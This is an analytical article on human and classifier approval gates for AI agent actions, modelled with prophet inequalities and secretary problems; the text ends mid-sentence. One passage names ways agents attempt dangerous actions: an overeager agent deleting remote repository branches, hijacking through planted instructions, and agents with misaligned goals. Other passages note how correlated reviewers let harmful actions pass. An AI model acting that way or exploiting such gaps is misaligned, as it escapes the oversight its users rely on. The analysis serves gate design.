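# Human approval gates on AI agent actions: what sequential review does to the quality of the chosen action

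## What an approval gate is and how to model it

An approval gate is a rule that an AI agent's action runs only after a reviewer has approved it. The agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or placing orders. The reviewer is most often the person who set the task, and sometimes a second model acting for that person. People install gates to stop harmful actions, but a gate also influences which of several acceptable actions runs, because most tasks allow several approaches, the reviewer sees them one at a time, and the agent often responds to a refusal by trying another. How much this lowers the quality of the chosen action is a question about sequential choice under uncertainty, and mathematicians have studied closely related problems for half a century.

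### Two gates in use

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode in which it stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In Anthropic's example, the agent is about to run a project's tests. The user sees a short description, the exact command (`npm test`) and four choices: approve it once, approve it and allow commands of that form in future, approve it and hand later reviews to an automatic classifier, or refuse.

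A refusal's effect depends on how the user refuses. A bare "No" normally stops the agent's turn. If the user types a comment with the "No", the agent receives it as the reason for the denial and continues working. The same program has a plan mode, where the agent explores the code and proposes a whole course of action before it edits anything. The user can approve the plan or keep planning and explain what to change, so refusing a plan amounts to asking for a better one.

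OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. Under the standard settings in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files and run commands freely within its working directory, but it must ask before editing anything outside that directory or using the network. Requests go to the user unless someone has configured a reviewer agent to handle them. If the reviewer agent times out, the action does not run.

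Claude Code now opens interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users had been accepting 93% of the manual prompts. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a human takes over. If no human is available, the process terminates.

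Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, treat the approval gate as a general pattern with three stages. Some rules block an action outright, others approve it outright, and a human decides whatever is left. They sort actions by reversibility and by how much damage a mistake would do. In a mathematical model, a blocked action has approval probability 0 and a pre-approved action has probability 1, so only the actions left to the human make the agent's choice difficult.

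### The model

*Prophet Inequalities with Delayed and Uncertain Acceptance* (Martinez, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) defines a model that fits this kind of gate fairly well. The agent has one decision to make, and $n$ candidate actions come up in order. The $i$-th action has a value $X_i \ge 0$, which the agent learns when the action comes up, and a verdict $A_i$, which is 1 if the reviewer would approve the action and 0 otherwise. The agent knows each acceptance probability $p_i = P(A_i = 1)$ and the distribution of each $X_i$ in advance. All the values and verdicts are independent of one another.

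At each step the agent either submits the candidate action or passes it over for good. The first approved submission runs, the agent collects its value, and the process ends. After a refusal the agent moves on to the next candidate, and if the candidates run out it collects nothing. The full model also has a random delay between submission and verdict, during which other candidates go by. With that delay set to zero, the best the agent can expect from step $i$ onwards is

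$$V_i = E\left[\max\left(V_{i+1},\; p_i X_i + (1-p_i)V_{i+1}\right)\right], \qquad V_{n+1} = 0.$$

The first term inside the maximum is the value of skipping the action, and the second is the value of submitting it. An agent that submits the action collects $X_i$ with probability $p_i$ and otherwise gets the value of the remaining candidates.

The model covers only one such decision, while a long coding session contains many. The list of candidates in the model is also fixed, but a real agent that is told why the reviewer refused can propose an action that wasn't on the list.

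Martinez and colleagues judge the agent's performance by comparing it with two imaginary, better-informed choosers. The prophet knows every value and every verdict in advance and takes the best action that the reviewer would approve, so its expected value is $E[\max_i A_i X_i]$. The value-aware chooser knows all the values in advance but none of the verdicts, and it must still go through the candidates in order and risk refusal, as the agent does. In their example about flats, this chooser is an estate agent who values every property perfectly but cannot predict the landlords' verdicts. The value-aware chooser is more realistic for software, because an agent that drafts and assesses all its options before submitting any has roughly the same information.

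The competitive ratio is the agent's expected value divided by the benchmark's. A ratio of 0.8 against the prophet means the agent collects, on average, 80% of what it would with perfect foresight. A worst-case guarantee is a lower bound on that ratio that holds for any number of actions, value distributions and acceptance probabilities the model allows.

### Three offers, worked by hand

Suppose an agent has to rent a server for an overnight job. Three offers arrive one at a time, each expires when the next one arrives, and a human must approve the spending. Each offer's value is its usefulness minus its cost, in arbitrary units.

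| Offer | Value | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from a supplier with standing approval | 4 | 1 |
| 2, from a new supplier | 10 or 2, equally likely | 1/2 |
| 3, from a new supplier | 6 | 1/2 |

The agent finds out whether the second offer is worth 10 or 2 only when it arrives. To find the agent's best policy, start at the end. With only the third offer left, submitting it brings 6 half the time, so that position is worth 3. One step earlier, if the second offer turns out to be worth 10, the agent submits it and collects 10 half the time. The other half of the time it falls back on the third offer. That makes 5 + 1.5 = 6.5. If the second offer is worth 2, the agent does better to let it go and wait, which is worth 3. The average of 6.5 and 3 is 4.75. This beats the certain 4 on the table at the start, so the agent passes over the first offer and its expected value is 4.75. (The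 policy also leaves the job without any server three times in eight, a risk the agent accepts because it is maximising an average.)

The value-aware chooser knows from the start what the second offer will be worth. If it will be worth 10, the chooser acts as the agent does and expects 6.5. If it will be worth 2, waiting is worth only 3, so the chooser takes the first offer and gets 4. Its overall expected value is the average of 6.5 and 4, which is 5.25.

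A quarter of the time, the second offer is worth 10 and the reviewer would approve it, so the prophet takes it. The rest of the time, the prophet takes the third offer if the reviewer would approve it and the first if not, which averages 5. The prophet's expected value is therefore 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25.

So the agent's competitive ratio is 4.75/6.25 = 0.76 against the prophet and 4.75/5.25, about 0.90, against the value-aware chooser. Most of the shortfall here comes from the agent not knowing the verdicts.

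A ratio like 0.76 compares the agent with a prophet facing the same reviewer, so it does not measure the share of value that survives review. If the reviewer approved everything, the same agent would skip the first offer, take the second when it was worth 10 and otherwise take the third, for an average of 8. Review therefore lowers the agent's average by 3.25 units, but the ratio reflects only 1.5 of them. The other 1.75 are missing from the prophet's score too, because even a prophet cannot run an action that the reviewer would refuse. An agent can have a perfect ratio and still achieve very little under a reviewer who refuses nearly everything.

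### Where the theorems come from

The prophet comes from optimal stopping, the branch of probability about when to stop watching a random sequence and keep the current value. Krengel and Sucheston (1977), in *Semiamarts and finite values*, began comparing a chooser who sees the values one by one with a prophet who foresees them all. Bounds on the gap between the two are called prophet inequalities, and the classical one guarantees the chooser at least half the prophet's expected value. Samuel-Cahn (1984), in *Comparison of Threshold Stop Rules and Maximum for Independent Nonnegative Random Variables*, proved that the chooser can reach that half by setting a single threshold in advance, at the median of the largest value in the sequence, and stopping at the first value to clear it.

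In that classical setting nobody can refuse the chooser. Related work on hiring introduced refusals by letting candidates turn down an employer's offer. Martinez and colleagues add refusals to the prophet setting, and their examples are a student applying for flats, researchers submitting a manuscript to one journal after another, and new employees on probation. None of this work is about AI agents. Treating a landlord or a journal editor as the reviewer, and a flat or a manuscript as the candidate action, is an interpretation of the theorems, and it is reliable only to the extent that a particular gate fits their assumptions.

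### What a designer has to settle first

That match turns on several facts about the gate, and the server example shows how much can depend on them.

One is whether passed-over actions stay available. Flats go to other tenants, and spot prices and maintenance windows expire, but a shell command that the agent decided against a minute ago will usually still run. Suppose the three suppliers held their offers open. The agent could look at all three, submit the best, and submit the next best after each refusal. It would then get the best offer that the reviewer was willing to approve, as the prophet does, and its expected value would rise from 4.75 to 6.25. A designer who applies a rule for expiring options to a gate where nothing expires loses that gain.

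The reviewer's delay also matters. If the third offer lapses while the reviewer is still considering the second, the agent gets only one chance with the new suppliers. Its best expected value drops to 4, while the prophet, who never waits for a verdict, still has 6.25. A refusal that ends the agent's turn, like the bare "No" in Claude Code, has the same effect as a very long delay because the agent can't take any later option. Martinez and colleagues draw the same equivalence in their setting, where a delay of $n-1$ steps leaves a refused chooser with no second attempt. A limit on the number of denials, such as the three in a row that end an auto-mode run, is an intermediate case that the basic model does not include.

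The model's least realistic assumption, for a safety gate, is that the verdict on an action is independent of its value. The acceptance probability can differ between candidates, so the designer can represent a reviewer who is wary of new suppliers, but a given supplier's offer is no more likely to be approved if it is worth 10 than if it is worth 2. Martinez and colleagues expect their results to hold even if an action's verdict depends on its own value, though they do not prove it. A related problem is the requirement that $X_i$ is never negative, which excludes harmful actions. A landlord who turns a student down is not protecting her from a bad flat, but a safety gate exists so that a reviewer can refuse actions such as a command that would wipe a database. If every candidate action is at least harmless, refusals can only lose value. The model can therefore be used to estimate the value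 lost to the gate's interference, but estimating the harm the gate prevents requires separate evidence about how often reviewers give a false approval, that is, approve an action they should have rejected.

One form of dependence is correlation between verdicts, where the reviewer's answer to one submission carries information about the answer to the next. Suppose the second and third offers come from the same unfamiliar company, which the reviewer either trusts or does not. If the reviewer refuses the second offer, the agent now knows that the third would be refused too. The agent's best expected value falls from 4.75 to 4, while the prophet's falls only from 6.25 to 6. Claude Code creates this kind of dependence by design when a user chooses "don't ask again", which makes approval certain for every later command that fits the saved rule.

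Correlated reviewers are a separate problem from correlated verdicts, and a gate can have either one without the other. Reviewers can be correlated only when several people or models judge the same action. If two reviewers each miss one harmful action in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, one harmful action in a hundred gets past both. If they make the same mistakes, because they had the same training or read the same misleading summary, one in ten still gets through and the second reviewer adds nothing. This makes approval weaker evidence that the action is safe, whereas correlated verdicts make it harder for the agent to find an action the reviewer will approve.

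Finally, the model gives each action a single value, which assumes that the agent and reviewer agree on what counts as good. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might attempt a dangerous action, and the assumption fits them to different degrees. An agent that misjudges how far an action's effects reach, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy, has the right aim but misestimates $X_i$. An overeager agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would allow. In one such incident that Anthropic recorded, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. The other two reasons are that an attacker has hijacked the agent through instructions planted in a file or web page, and that the agent is misaligned and has a goal of its own. In both cases the agent ranks its candidate actions by something other than the value the reviewer cares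 about, so any gain from a cleverer submission rule serves the attacker's goal or the agent's.

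## Deciding what to submit when options expire

Suppose the agent and the reviewer have the same preferences, verdicts are immediate and independent of one another, and the agent cannot return to a candidate action it has passed over. An agent bidding for spare computing capacity at a fluctuating price is roughly in this position, as is one that must fit a database migration into one of several maintenance windows. Each time an option comes up, the agent has to decide whether it is good enough to submit.

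### The submission rule

Let $V_i$ again be the most the agent can expect from candidate $i$ onwards. The recursion for it averages the larger of two values: $V_{i+1}$ for passing over action $i$, and $p_i X_i + (1-p_i)V_{i+1}$ for submitting it. To find out when submitting is better, subtract the value of passing from the value of submitting:

$$p_i X_i + (1-p_i)V_{i+1} - V_{i+1} = p_i\,(X_i - V_{i+1}).$$

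This is positive when $X_i$ is above $V_{i+1}$ and negative when it is below, whatever the acceptance probability. So the agent should submit exactly when $X_i \ge V_{i+1}$. (If the two are equal, or if the reviewer is certain to refuse, submitting and passing are worth the same.)

An agent deciding whether to submit an action should include the value of the candidates that remain if the reviewer refuses. Suppose an action is worth 5, the reviewer approves it half the time, and the remaining candidates are worth 3 on average. Submitting has an expected value of 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, while passing has an expected value of 3, so the agent should submit. Comparing only the discounted value, $p_i X_i = 2.5$, with the value of waiting would wrongly suggest passing.

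Acceptance probabilities do affect the decision, but only those of the actions still to come. Rearranging the recursion makes this easier to see:

$$V_i = V_{i+1} + p_i\,E\left[(X_i - V_{i+1})^+\right],$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ stands for the quantity in brackets if it is positive and for zero otherwise. The added term is never negative, so the threshold falls or stays level as the options run out. At the last candidate it is zero, and the agent submits whatever it has. If the reviewer becomes less likely to approve later actions, waiting is worth less and the agent should settle for less now. A stricter reviewer therefore calls for a less choosy agent.

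Martinez and colleagues motivate their model with a student who may choose to apply for a modest flat she will probably get rather than a better one she probably won't. If she hears back immediately after each application, that choice only makes sense if the modest flat comes up first. If the better one comes up first, she loses nothing by applying for it, however slim her chances, because she can still apply for the modest one if she is refused.

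This result holds only if refused submissions waste nothing. An agent that follows the rule will submit any action above the threshold, even one with a 1% chance of approval, and someone has to read all those requests. Suppose each submission takes up reviewer time worth $c$. The same subtraction then gives $p_i(X_i - V_{i+1}) - c$, so the agent should submit only when $X_i \ge V_{i+1} + c/p_i$, where the later $V$'s also account for $c$. The threshold now depends on the current action's chance of approval. If $c$ is 0.1, it rises by 0.125 for an action with an 80% chance and by 10 for an action with a 1% chance.

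### The same problem without a reviewer

Martinez and colleagues prove that, when verdicts are immediate, the gated problem is equivalent to the classical prophet problem. They call this the reduction lemma. Let $Z_i = A_i X_i$, which is the action's value if the reviewer would approve it and zero if not. Now imagine a chooser with no reviewer, who sees each $Z_i$ directly and either takes it or leaves it. If $W_i$ is the most this chooser can expect from step $i$ onwards, then

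$$W_i = E\left[\max(W_{i+1}, Z_i)\right] = W_{i+1} + E\left[(A_i X_i - W_{i+1})^+\right].$$

When $A_i = 0$, the last bracket is zero, because $W_{i+1}$ is never negative. When $A_i = 1$, it is $(X_i - W_{i+1})^+$. In both cases it equals $A_i (X_i - W_{i+1})^+$. The verdict is independent of the value, so its average is $p_i\,E[(X_i - W_{i+1})^+]$. This gives the same recursion as for $V_i$. Both sequences are zero after the last candidate, so they agree at every step by backward induction.

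The chooser's only advantage over the agent is that it sees $Z_i$, the current verdict, before it commits. The lemma shows that this advantage does not improve the outcome, so an agent that could perfectly predict the reviewer's verdict on the current action would do no better than one that submits the action and finds out. A model trained to predict verdicts could help the agent decide whether to wait by predicting verdicts on later actions, but predicting the current one would only save the reviewer some reading. If a refusal used up time, the lemma would fail, because other options could expire while the agent waited.

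When verdicts are immediate, the lemma also holds without the unrealistic assumption that an action's verdict is independent of its value. Let $p_i(x)$ be the chance that action $i$ is approved when it is worth $x$. The expected gain from submitting it is then $p_i(x)(x - V_{i+1})$, so the submission rule is unchanged. The average gain is $E[A_i (X_i - V_{i+1})^+]$, the same term as in the classical recursion. The lemma therefore covers a reviewer who is more likely to approve better actions, but it still requires each action's value and verdict to be independent of those of the other actions.

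### One threshold is enough for half

The optimal rule needs a different threshold at every step, and the agent can compute these thresholds only if it knows the distribution of every later value and every later acceptance probability. The agent still has a guarantee if it follows a much cruder rule, fixing one threshold $T$ in advance and submitting every action worth at least $T$ until the reviewer approves one.

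Let $M = E[\max_i A_i X_i]$ be the prophet's expected value, and let $q$ be the probability that no action in the sequence is both worth at least $T$ and acceptable to the reviewer. With probability $1-q$ some action runs and brings at least $T$, which contributes $(1-q)T$ to the agent's average.

The agent also collects whatever the action is worth above $T$. It reaches any given step with probability at least $q$, since it always gets that far when nothing in the sequence qualifies. Whether it gets there depends only on earlier actions, so step $i$ contributes at least $q\,E[(Z_i - T)^+]$. Summed over all the steps, these excesses come to at least $q(M - T)$, because the prophet's action cannot exceed $T$ by more than all the excesses put together. So the agent's expected value is at least

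$$(1-q)\,T + q\,(M - T).$$

If $T = M/2$, then $T$ and $M - T$ are both $M/2$, so the expression equals $M/2$ for any $q$. If $T$ is instead the median of the prophet's value, then $q = 1/2$ and the expression is again $M/2$. The median is Samuel-Cahn's threshold. Arsenis and Kleinberg (2022) describe both thresholds in *Individual Fairness in Prophet Inequalities* and credit the first, half the prophet's average, to Kleinberg and Weinberg.

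The two thresholds have the same guarantee, but they can perform quite differently on a given problem. In the example of the three server offers, the prophet expects 6.25. An agent with a threshold of half that, 3.125, submits the first offer, which is worth 4 and has standing approval, and stops. The median of the prophet's value is 6, and an agent with that threshold happens to follow the optimal policy, worth 4.75. In the example of three uniform values below, the median threshold does much worse than half the prophet's expected value.

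### Why no rule can guarantee more

Suppose the first action is worth 1 and the reviewer is sure to approve it. After it comes an action worth $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number, and the reviewer approves this one with probability $\varepsilon$. An agent that submits the first action gets 1. An agent that waits gets $1/\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon$, which is also 1 on average, and choosing between the two at random makes no difference. The prophet takes the large prize when the reviewer would approve it and the sure action when not, and so expects

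$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{1}{\varepsilon} + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1 = 2 - \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the large prize is worth 100 and the agent's ratio is 1/1.99, a little over 0.50. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the ratio approaches one half.

Arsenis and Kleinberg analyze the classical version of this case, in which there is no reviewer and the second value is itself random, either $1/\varepsilon$ or zero. By the reduction lemma, the agent faces the same problem in both versions, but the value-aware chooser does not. In the classical version, this chooser knows in advance whether the second value is $1/\varepsilon$, so it does as well as the prophet. In the gated version, both values are fixed and known to everyone and only the verdict is uncertain, so the value-aware chooser gets 1, like the agent.

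### What it is worth to know the values in advance

An agent may know the values in advance even when the options expire, for instance if a published timetable lists all the maintenance windows. Martinez and colleagues show that the value-aware chooser gets at least $1/(2-p)$ of the prophet's expected value, where $p$ is the lowest acceptance probability among the candidates. If every action has at least an even chance of approval, this bound is at least 2/3. At $p = 0.8$ it is 0.83, and at $p = 1$ the chooser's expected value equals the prophet's.

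The proof fixes the values and looks for the worst case in four steps.

1. Swap two neighbouring actions if the more valuable one comes first. The prophet doesn't care about order, but the chooser can only lose by the swap, because when it would submit both and the reviewer would approve both, it now ends up with the lesser one. The worst order therefore runs from the least valuable action to the most valuable.
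2. In that order, once an action is worth submitting, so is every later one, since the values rise while the value of waiting falls. The chooser ignores the early actions and then submits everything.
3. Replace all the ignored actions with a single sure action, worth exactly what the chooser expects to get. The chooser's expected value stays the same and the prophet's can only go up.
4. Call that value 1, and make the prophet's expected value as large as possible without letting the chooser expect more than 1 from going on. One risky action is enough to do this, worth $1/p$ and approved with probability $p$. The prophet then expects $p \cdot (1/p) + (1-p) = 2 - p$.

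This is the case from the previous section, except that $\varepsilon$ can no longer be made arbitrarily small. The damage there came from a valuable option with almost no chance of approval, and no such option exists when the reviewer gives every option a decent chance.

The lower bound depends on the lowest acceptance probability among the candidate actions, so it can't be calculated from an average approval rate. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of manual prompts. If every candidate action had at least that chance of acceptance, the lower bound would be about 0.93, but a single candidate that the reviewer almost always refuses lowers it towards one half.

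High approval rates raise the floor only for an agent that already knows the values of its actions. If the agent learns each value only as the action comes up, the floor stays at one half even when the reviewer approves everything, because the classical example that attains this bound involves no refusals.

Knowing the actions' values can still help when approval rates are low. Martinez and colleagues construct a family of cases that show this. In one, fifty actions worth 1 come first, each with a 10% chance of approval. The last action is a long shot, worth 1,000 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, and it also has a 10% chance of approval. Allowing for refusals, the long shot is worth 1 on average, so the agent expects 1 whether it waits or submits earlier actions. The value-aware chooser waits only when it knows the long shot is worth 1,000, and otherwise submits the earlier actions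 one after another until the reviewer approves one. It expects 1.985, nearly double what the agent expects, while the prophet expects 1.994.

Martinez and colleagues prove that the agent always gets at least half of what the value-aware chooser gets. The agent's worst case against that chooser can't coincide with the chooser's worst case against the prophet. The agent's ratio against the prophet is the product of these two ratios, so if both were one half, it would be a quarter, which is below the agent's guaranteed minimum against the prophet.

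### Three values between 0 and 1

These floors describe extreme cases, so it is worth seeing what happens in an ordinary one. Let three actions come up, each with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the reviewer approve each with probability 0.8. For a uniform value, the average of $(X - v)^+$ is $(1-v)^2/2$, so the recursion becomes

$$V_i = V_{i+1} + 0.4\,(1 - V_{i+1})^2.$$

The value after the last action is zero, so working backward gives $V_3 = 0.4$, $V_2 = 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.544$, and $V_1 = 0.627$. The agent should submit the first action if it is worth at least 0.544, the second if it is worth at least 0.4, and the last whatever its worth.

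For the prophet, the chance that $A_i X_i$ is at most $t$ is $0.2 + 0.8t$, since the reviewer refuses a fifth of the time. The best of three therefore averages

$$1 - \int_0^1 (0.2 + 0.8t)^3\,dt = 0.688.$$

Without a gate, the recursion is $V_i = (1 + V_{i+1}^2)/2$, which Demers traces to Moser's 1956 work in *The Duration of Optimal Stopping Problems*. It gives expected values of 0.5, 0.625 and 0.695 with one, two and three options left, while the best of three uniform values averages 0.75.

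| | No gate | Gate, acceptance probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for the three actions | 0.625, 0.5, 0 | 0.544, 0.4, 0 |
| Agent's expected value | 0.695 | 0.627 |
| Prophet's expected value | 0.75 | 0.688 |
| Competitive ratio | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The agent's ratio is far above one half. The gate lowers the agent's expected value by about 10%. This loss is smaller than the reviewer's 20% refusal rate because a refused agent often has another action to try. The reviewer reads 1.17 submissions per decision on average. About one decision in fifteen ends with no action being run, which never happens without the gate.

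The value-aware chooser's expected value is 0.657, almost exactly halfway between the agent's and the prophet's, so not knowing the later values and not knowing the verdicts each lower the agent's expected value by about 0.03. The ratio of the chooser's expected value to the prophet's is 0.96, compared with a floor of 0.83.

The first single threshold, half the prophet's average, is 0.344. An agent that uses it throughout averages 0.600, about 96% of the optimum. The second, the median, is 0.742. An agent that uses it throughout averages only 0.436, because half its decisions end with no action running. Choosing the better threshold matters much more here than replacing it with the full optimal rule.

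If the reviewer approves only half of what it sees, the thresholds drop to 0.391, 0.25 and 0, and the agent's expected value drops to 0.483. The ratio of the agent's expected value to the prophet's is still 0.91 because the prophet's expected value also drops.

### When the agent can only rank its options

So far, the agent has scored each action and known in advance how the scores are distributed. Some agents can do neither. An agent might be able to tell that one migration plan is better than another without being able to score either. It can then only rank the current action against those it has already seen.

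Mathematicians call this the secretary problem. An employer interviews applicants in random order and must hire or reject each one on the spot. The usual aim is to maximise the chance of hiring the best applicant. For a long sequence, the best rule is to pass over the first $1/e$ (about 37%) of applicants and then hire the next one who is better than all the earlier ones. The chance of success is also $1/e$.

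Smith added refusals to the secretary problem in *A Secretary Problem with Uncertain Employment* (1975). Each applicant refuses an offer with probability $1-p$, regardless of rank, and the employer can then keep looking. At an approval gate, the agent should pass over the first fraction $p^{1/(1-p)}$ of the sequence, then submit each action that is better than all earlier ones until the reviewer approves one.

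The formula takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the agent passes over a fraction $x$ of a long sequence. The $k$-th action is the best so far with probability $1/k$, and the reviewer approves it with probability $p$, so it ends the search with probability $p/k$. Multiplying the factors $1 - p/k$ from position $xn$ to position $tn$ gives roughly $(x/t)^p$, the chance that the search is still going at $t$. The overall best action is equally likely to be anywhere, and the agent runs it if the search gets that far and the reviewer approves. The chance of success is therefore

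$$S(x) = p\int_x^1 \left(\frac{x}{t}\right)^p dt = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(x^p - x\right).$$

$S(x)$ is largest where $p\,x^{p-1} = 1$, which means $x = p^{1/(1-p)}$. At this value $S(x) = x$, so the optimal fraction to pass over equals the chance of success. Both are $0.5^2$, or one quarter, at $p = 0.5$, and both approach the classical answer of $1/e$ as $p$ approaches 1.

| Acceptance probability | Fraction to pass over, and chance of running the best action | Chance that nothing runs |
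|---|---|---|
| close to 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

As with the thresholds, the agent should start submitting earlier when the reviewer is stricter, since it will need more attempts. The last column comes from setting $t = 1$ in $(x/t)^p$. Smith's rule very often ends with nothing running, because it maximizes only the chance of running the single best action and counts the second best as no better than nothing. A simple fix is to submit the last action regardless of its rank. This can't reduce the chance of running the best action, because no later options remain.

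Real sequences are short, and the fraction has to be converted to a whole number. *Asymptotic Rounding Laws for Optimal Thresholds in Secretary Problems* (Sánchez Galán, 2026) gives the exact success probability for any length and a rounding rule for long sequences. The rule is to compute $xn + p(1-x)/2$, where $x$ is the fraction above, and round down. For ten actions and a reviewer who approves half of them, this gives 2.5 + 0.19 = 2.69, so the agent passes over the first two. Under the exact formula, two is also the best number, and the chance of running the best of the ten actions is 27%.

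*A Secretary Problem with Uncertain Employment* (Ano, Tamaki and Hu, 1996) extends the problem to an employer who can make only a limited number of offers, and derives the optimal strategy. An agent that must stop after a set number of denials is in a similar position. In *On a Generalization of the Secretary Problem with Uncertain Selection*, Tamaki and Ohno let the chance of refusal depend on the applicant's rank, as it would if a reviewer could recognise good actions. They found it hard to give general guidelines for the optimal policy in that case and concentrated on a simplified version.

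### The robust ratio

For most purposes the second-best action is nearly as good as the best, and an agent is of little use if it leaves a server unpatched two times in three because it was holding out for the ideal patch. Smith's objective also doesn't account for the fact that the reviewer may refuse the best action. Tamaki proposed maximising the chance of running the best action that the reviewer would approve. Perez-Salazar, Singh and Toriello (2024), in *Robust Online Selection with Uncertain Offer Acceptance*, consider this more realistic but often too selective, and propose a different measure. They had online advertising in mind, where the "reviewer" is a user who may or may not click.

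Their robust ratio compares two probabilities for every number $k$ from 1 to $n$. One is the chance that the agent ends up running one of the $k$ best actions. The other is the chance that the reviewer would approve at least one of those $k$, which is $1 - (1-p)^k$ and is the most that anybody could achieve. The robust ratio is the smallest of these comparisons:

$$\gamma = \min_{k}\; \frac{P(\text{one of the } k \text{ best actions runs})}{1 - (1-p)^k}.$$

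If the reviewer would approve one of the top three actions, an agent with a robust ratio of 0.4 has at least a 40% chance of running one of those three. The same holds for the top $k$ actions for every $k$, so the agent doesn't have to know which $k$ matters.

This also leads to a guarantee about value. Suppose the actions do have values, $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots \ge v_n \ge 0$, which the agent can't see, and set $v_{n+1} = 0$. The value of whichever action runs is the sum of the steps $v_k - v_{k+1}$ over every $k$ for which that action is among the $k$ best. The agent's average is therefore

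$$\sum_{k=1}^n (v_k - v_{k+1})\,P(\text{one of the } k \text{ best actions runs}),$$

and each probability in the sum is at least $\gamma$ times the corresponding one for the prophet. So the agent gets at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the prophet's expected value, whatever the values are. If the $k$ best actions are all worth 1 and the rest nothing, with $k$ chosen where the agent's ratio is lowest, it gets exactly that fraction. For this reason the rule with the best robust ratio also has the best value guarantee of any rule that uses only ranks.

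When $p$ is at least about 0.594, the best rule for long sequences is Smith's, which has a robust ratio of $p^{p/(1-p)}$. This ratio is 0.41 at $p = 0.8$ and falls to 0.37 as $p$ approaches 1. The guarantee weakens as the reviewer becomes more lenient because the prophet gains more from leniency than the agent does. If the reviewer approves everything, the prophet always takes the single best action, which an agent with only ranks finds hard to identify in time.

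When $p$ is below 0.594, Smith's rule is too selective. At $p = 0.2$, no action runs 67% of the time, so the rule's robust ratio is at most 0.33 in a long sequence, where the reviewer would almost certainly approve something. Under the rules Perez-Salazar and colleagues propose, the agent submits nothing at first, then any new best action, then anything in the top two so far, then anything in the top three, and so on. These rules guarantee a robust ratio of at least 0.466 for every $p$ below 0.594, and at least 0.51 as $p$ approaches zero. A simpler version guarantees $1/e$. At $p = 0.2$, it has the agent pass over the first 37% of actions and then submit anything in the top five so far. No rule can have a robust ratio above 0.745 for arbitrarily long sequences, however small $p$ is.

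A designer who knows $n$ and $p$ can compute the best rule exactly. Perez-Salazar and colleagues express it as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that ordinary software solves quickly. Its variables $x_{t,s}$ are the chances that the agent reaches the $t$-th action, finds that it ranks $s$-th so far, and submits it. Each earlier submission ends the search with probability $p$, and the $t$-th action is equally likely to hold any of the $t$ possible ranks, so the variables must satisfy

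$$x_{t,s} \le \frac{1}{t}\left(1 - p\sum_{\tau<t}\sum_{\sigma\le\tau} x_{\tau,\sigma}\right).$$

The program then looks for the largest $\gamma$ that these variables can support at every $k$ at once. The best achievable ratio never rises as $n$ grows, so a lower bound for infinitely long sequences also holds for shorter ones. In numerical tests on actions with values, the resulting rules consistently outperformed Tamaki's when $p$ was below 0.2.

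These ratios are not directly comparable with the one-half guarantee. That guarantee holds for any order of arrival and for acceptance probabilities that differ between actions, but the agent must know how the values are distributed. The robust ratio holds without that knowledge, but only if the actions come up in random order and all have the same chance of approval. The first condition fails if the agent tends to think of its best ideas first, and the second fails if the reviewer is wary of some kinds of action.

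With three uniform values and $p = 0.8$, an agent that can only rank its actions does best by passing over the first, submitting the second if it is better than the first, and submitting the last regardless. Its expected value is 0.507, against 0.627 for an agent that sees the values. The difference of 0.12 is nearly twice the 0.068 that the agent lost to the gate itself, so in this example a designer would gain more by giving the agent a reliable way to score its actions than by removing the reviewer.

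## Deciding the order of submission when options stay available

An agent can often return to an action it passed over. If every candidate action stays available, and verdicts are still immediate and free, the agent should submit the actions from most to least valuable until the reviewer approves one.

### Best-first submission

An agent that does this gets exactly what the prophet gets, because the first action approved on the way down the list is the one the prophet takes, whatever the verdicts are. This is what happened in the server example when the suppliers held their offers open.

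This argument doesn't use probabilities, so it holds however the verdicts are correlated, and the agent doesn't need to know how likely the reviewer is to approve anything. But it requires that the verdict on an action not depend on when the agent submits it. That condition fails if the reviewer approves the fifth request just to stop the requests, or becomes stricter with each refusal.

An agent whose options expire may get only half of the prophet's expected value. If the options stay available, an agent with the same reviewer gets all of it, so the loss comes from options expiring rather than from review.

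In the earlier example of three uniform values and a reviewer who approves 80% of submissions, best-first submission raises the agent's expected value from 0.627 to 0.688. An agent that can only rank its actions gains much more, from 0.507 to 0.688, because best-first submission needs only the ranking. The reviewer's workload rises only slightly, from 1.17 submissions per decision to 1.24.

### Which actions stay available

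Most of a coding agent's work stays available. A patch it wrote but didn't submit is still there ten minutes later, although the surrounding code may have changed. The patch can then conflict with another, meaning the version-control system can't combine the two without help. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) examines this by replaying merges for 747 pairs of pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting approval, and *AgenticFlict* (2026) is a large dataset of such conflicts. A conflict lowers a patch's value, but the agent can often repair the patch and still submit it.

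A trade at a quoted price does expire, because the market can move while a customer reviews it. Robinhood, a retail broker, now lets customers connect their own AI agents. According to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*, the agents show trade previews where appropriate before submitting orders, and customers can choose to approve every credit card charge by hand.

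One way around this is to get the verdict before the option appears. AP2 is a protocol for payments by AI agents, and its *Life of a Transaction* gives the example "buy these shoes when the price drops below $100". The user approves the agent's understanding of the instruction in advance, and the agent can then buy in the user's absence. In this mode, the user signs constraints, and a verifier checks the final purchase against them. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the request can still require the user to confirm. In terms of the model, a purchase within the signed limits has an acceptance probability close to 1 and no wait.

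### When each review has a cost

As with expiring options, the agent may waste the reviewer's time on actions that have little chance of approval, so let each submission again cost $c$. Suppose also that the verdicts are independent. If the agent submits action $i$, the reviewer approves it with probability $p_i$, so

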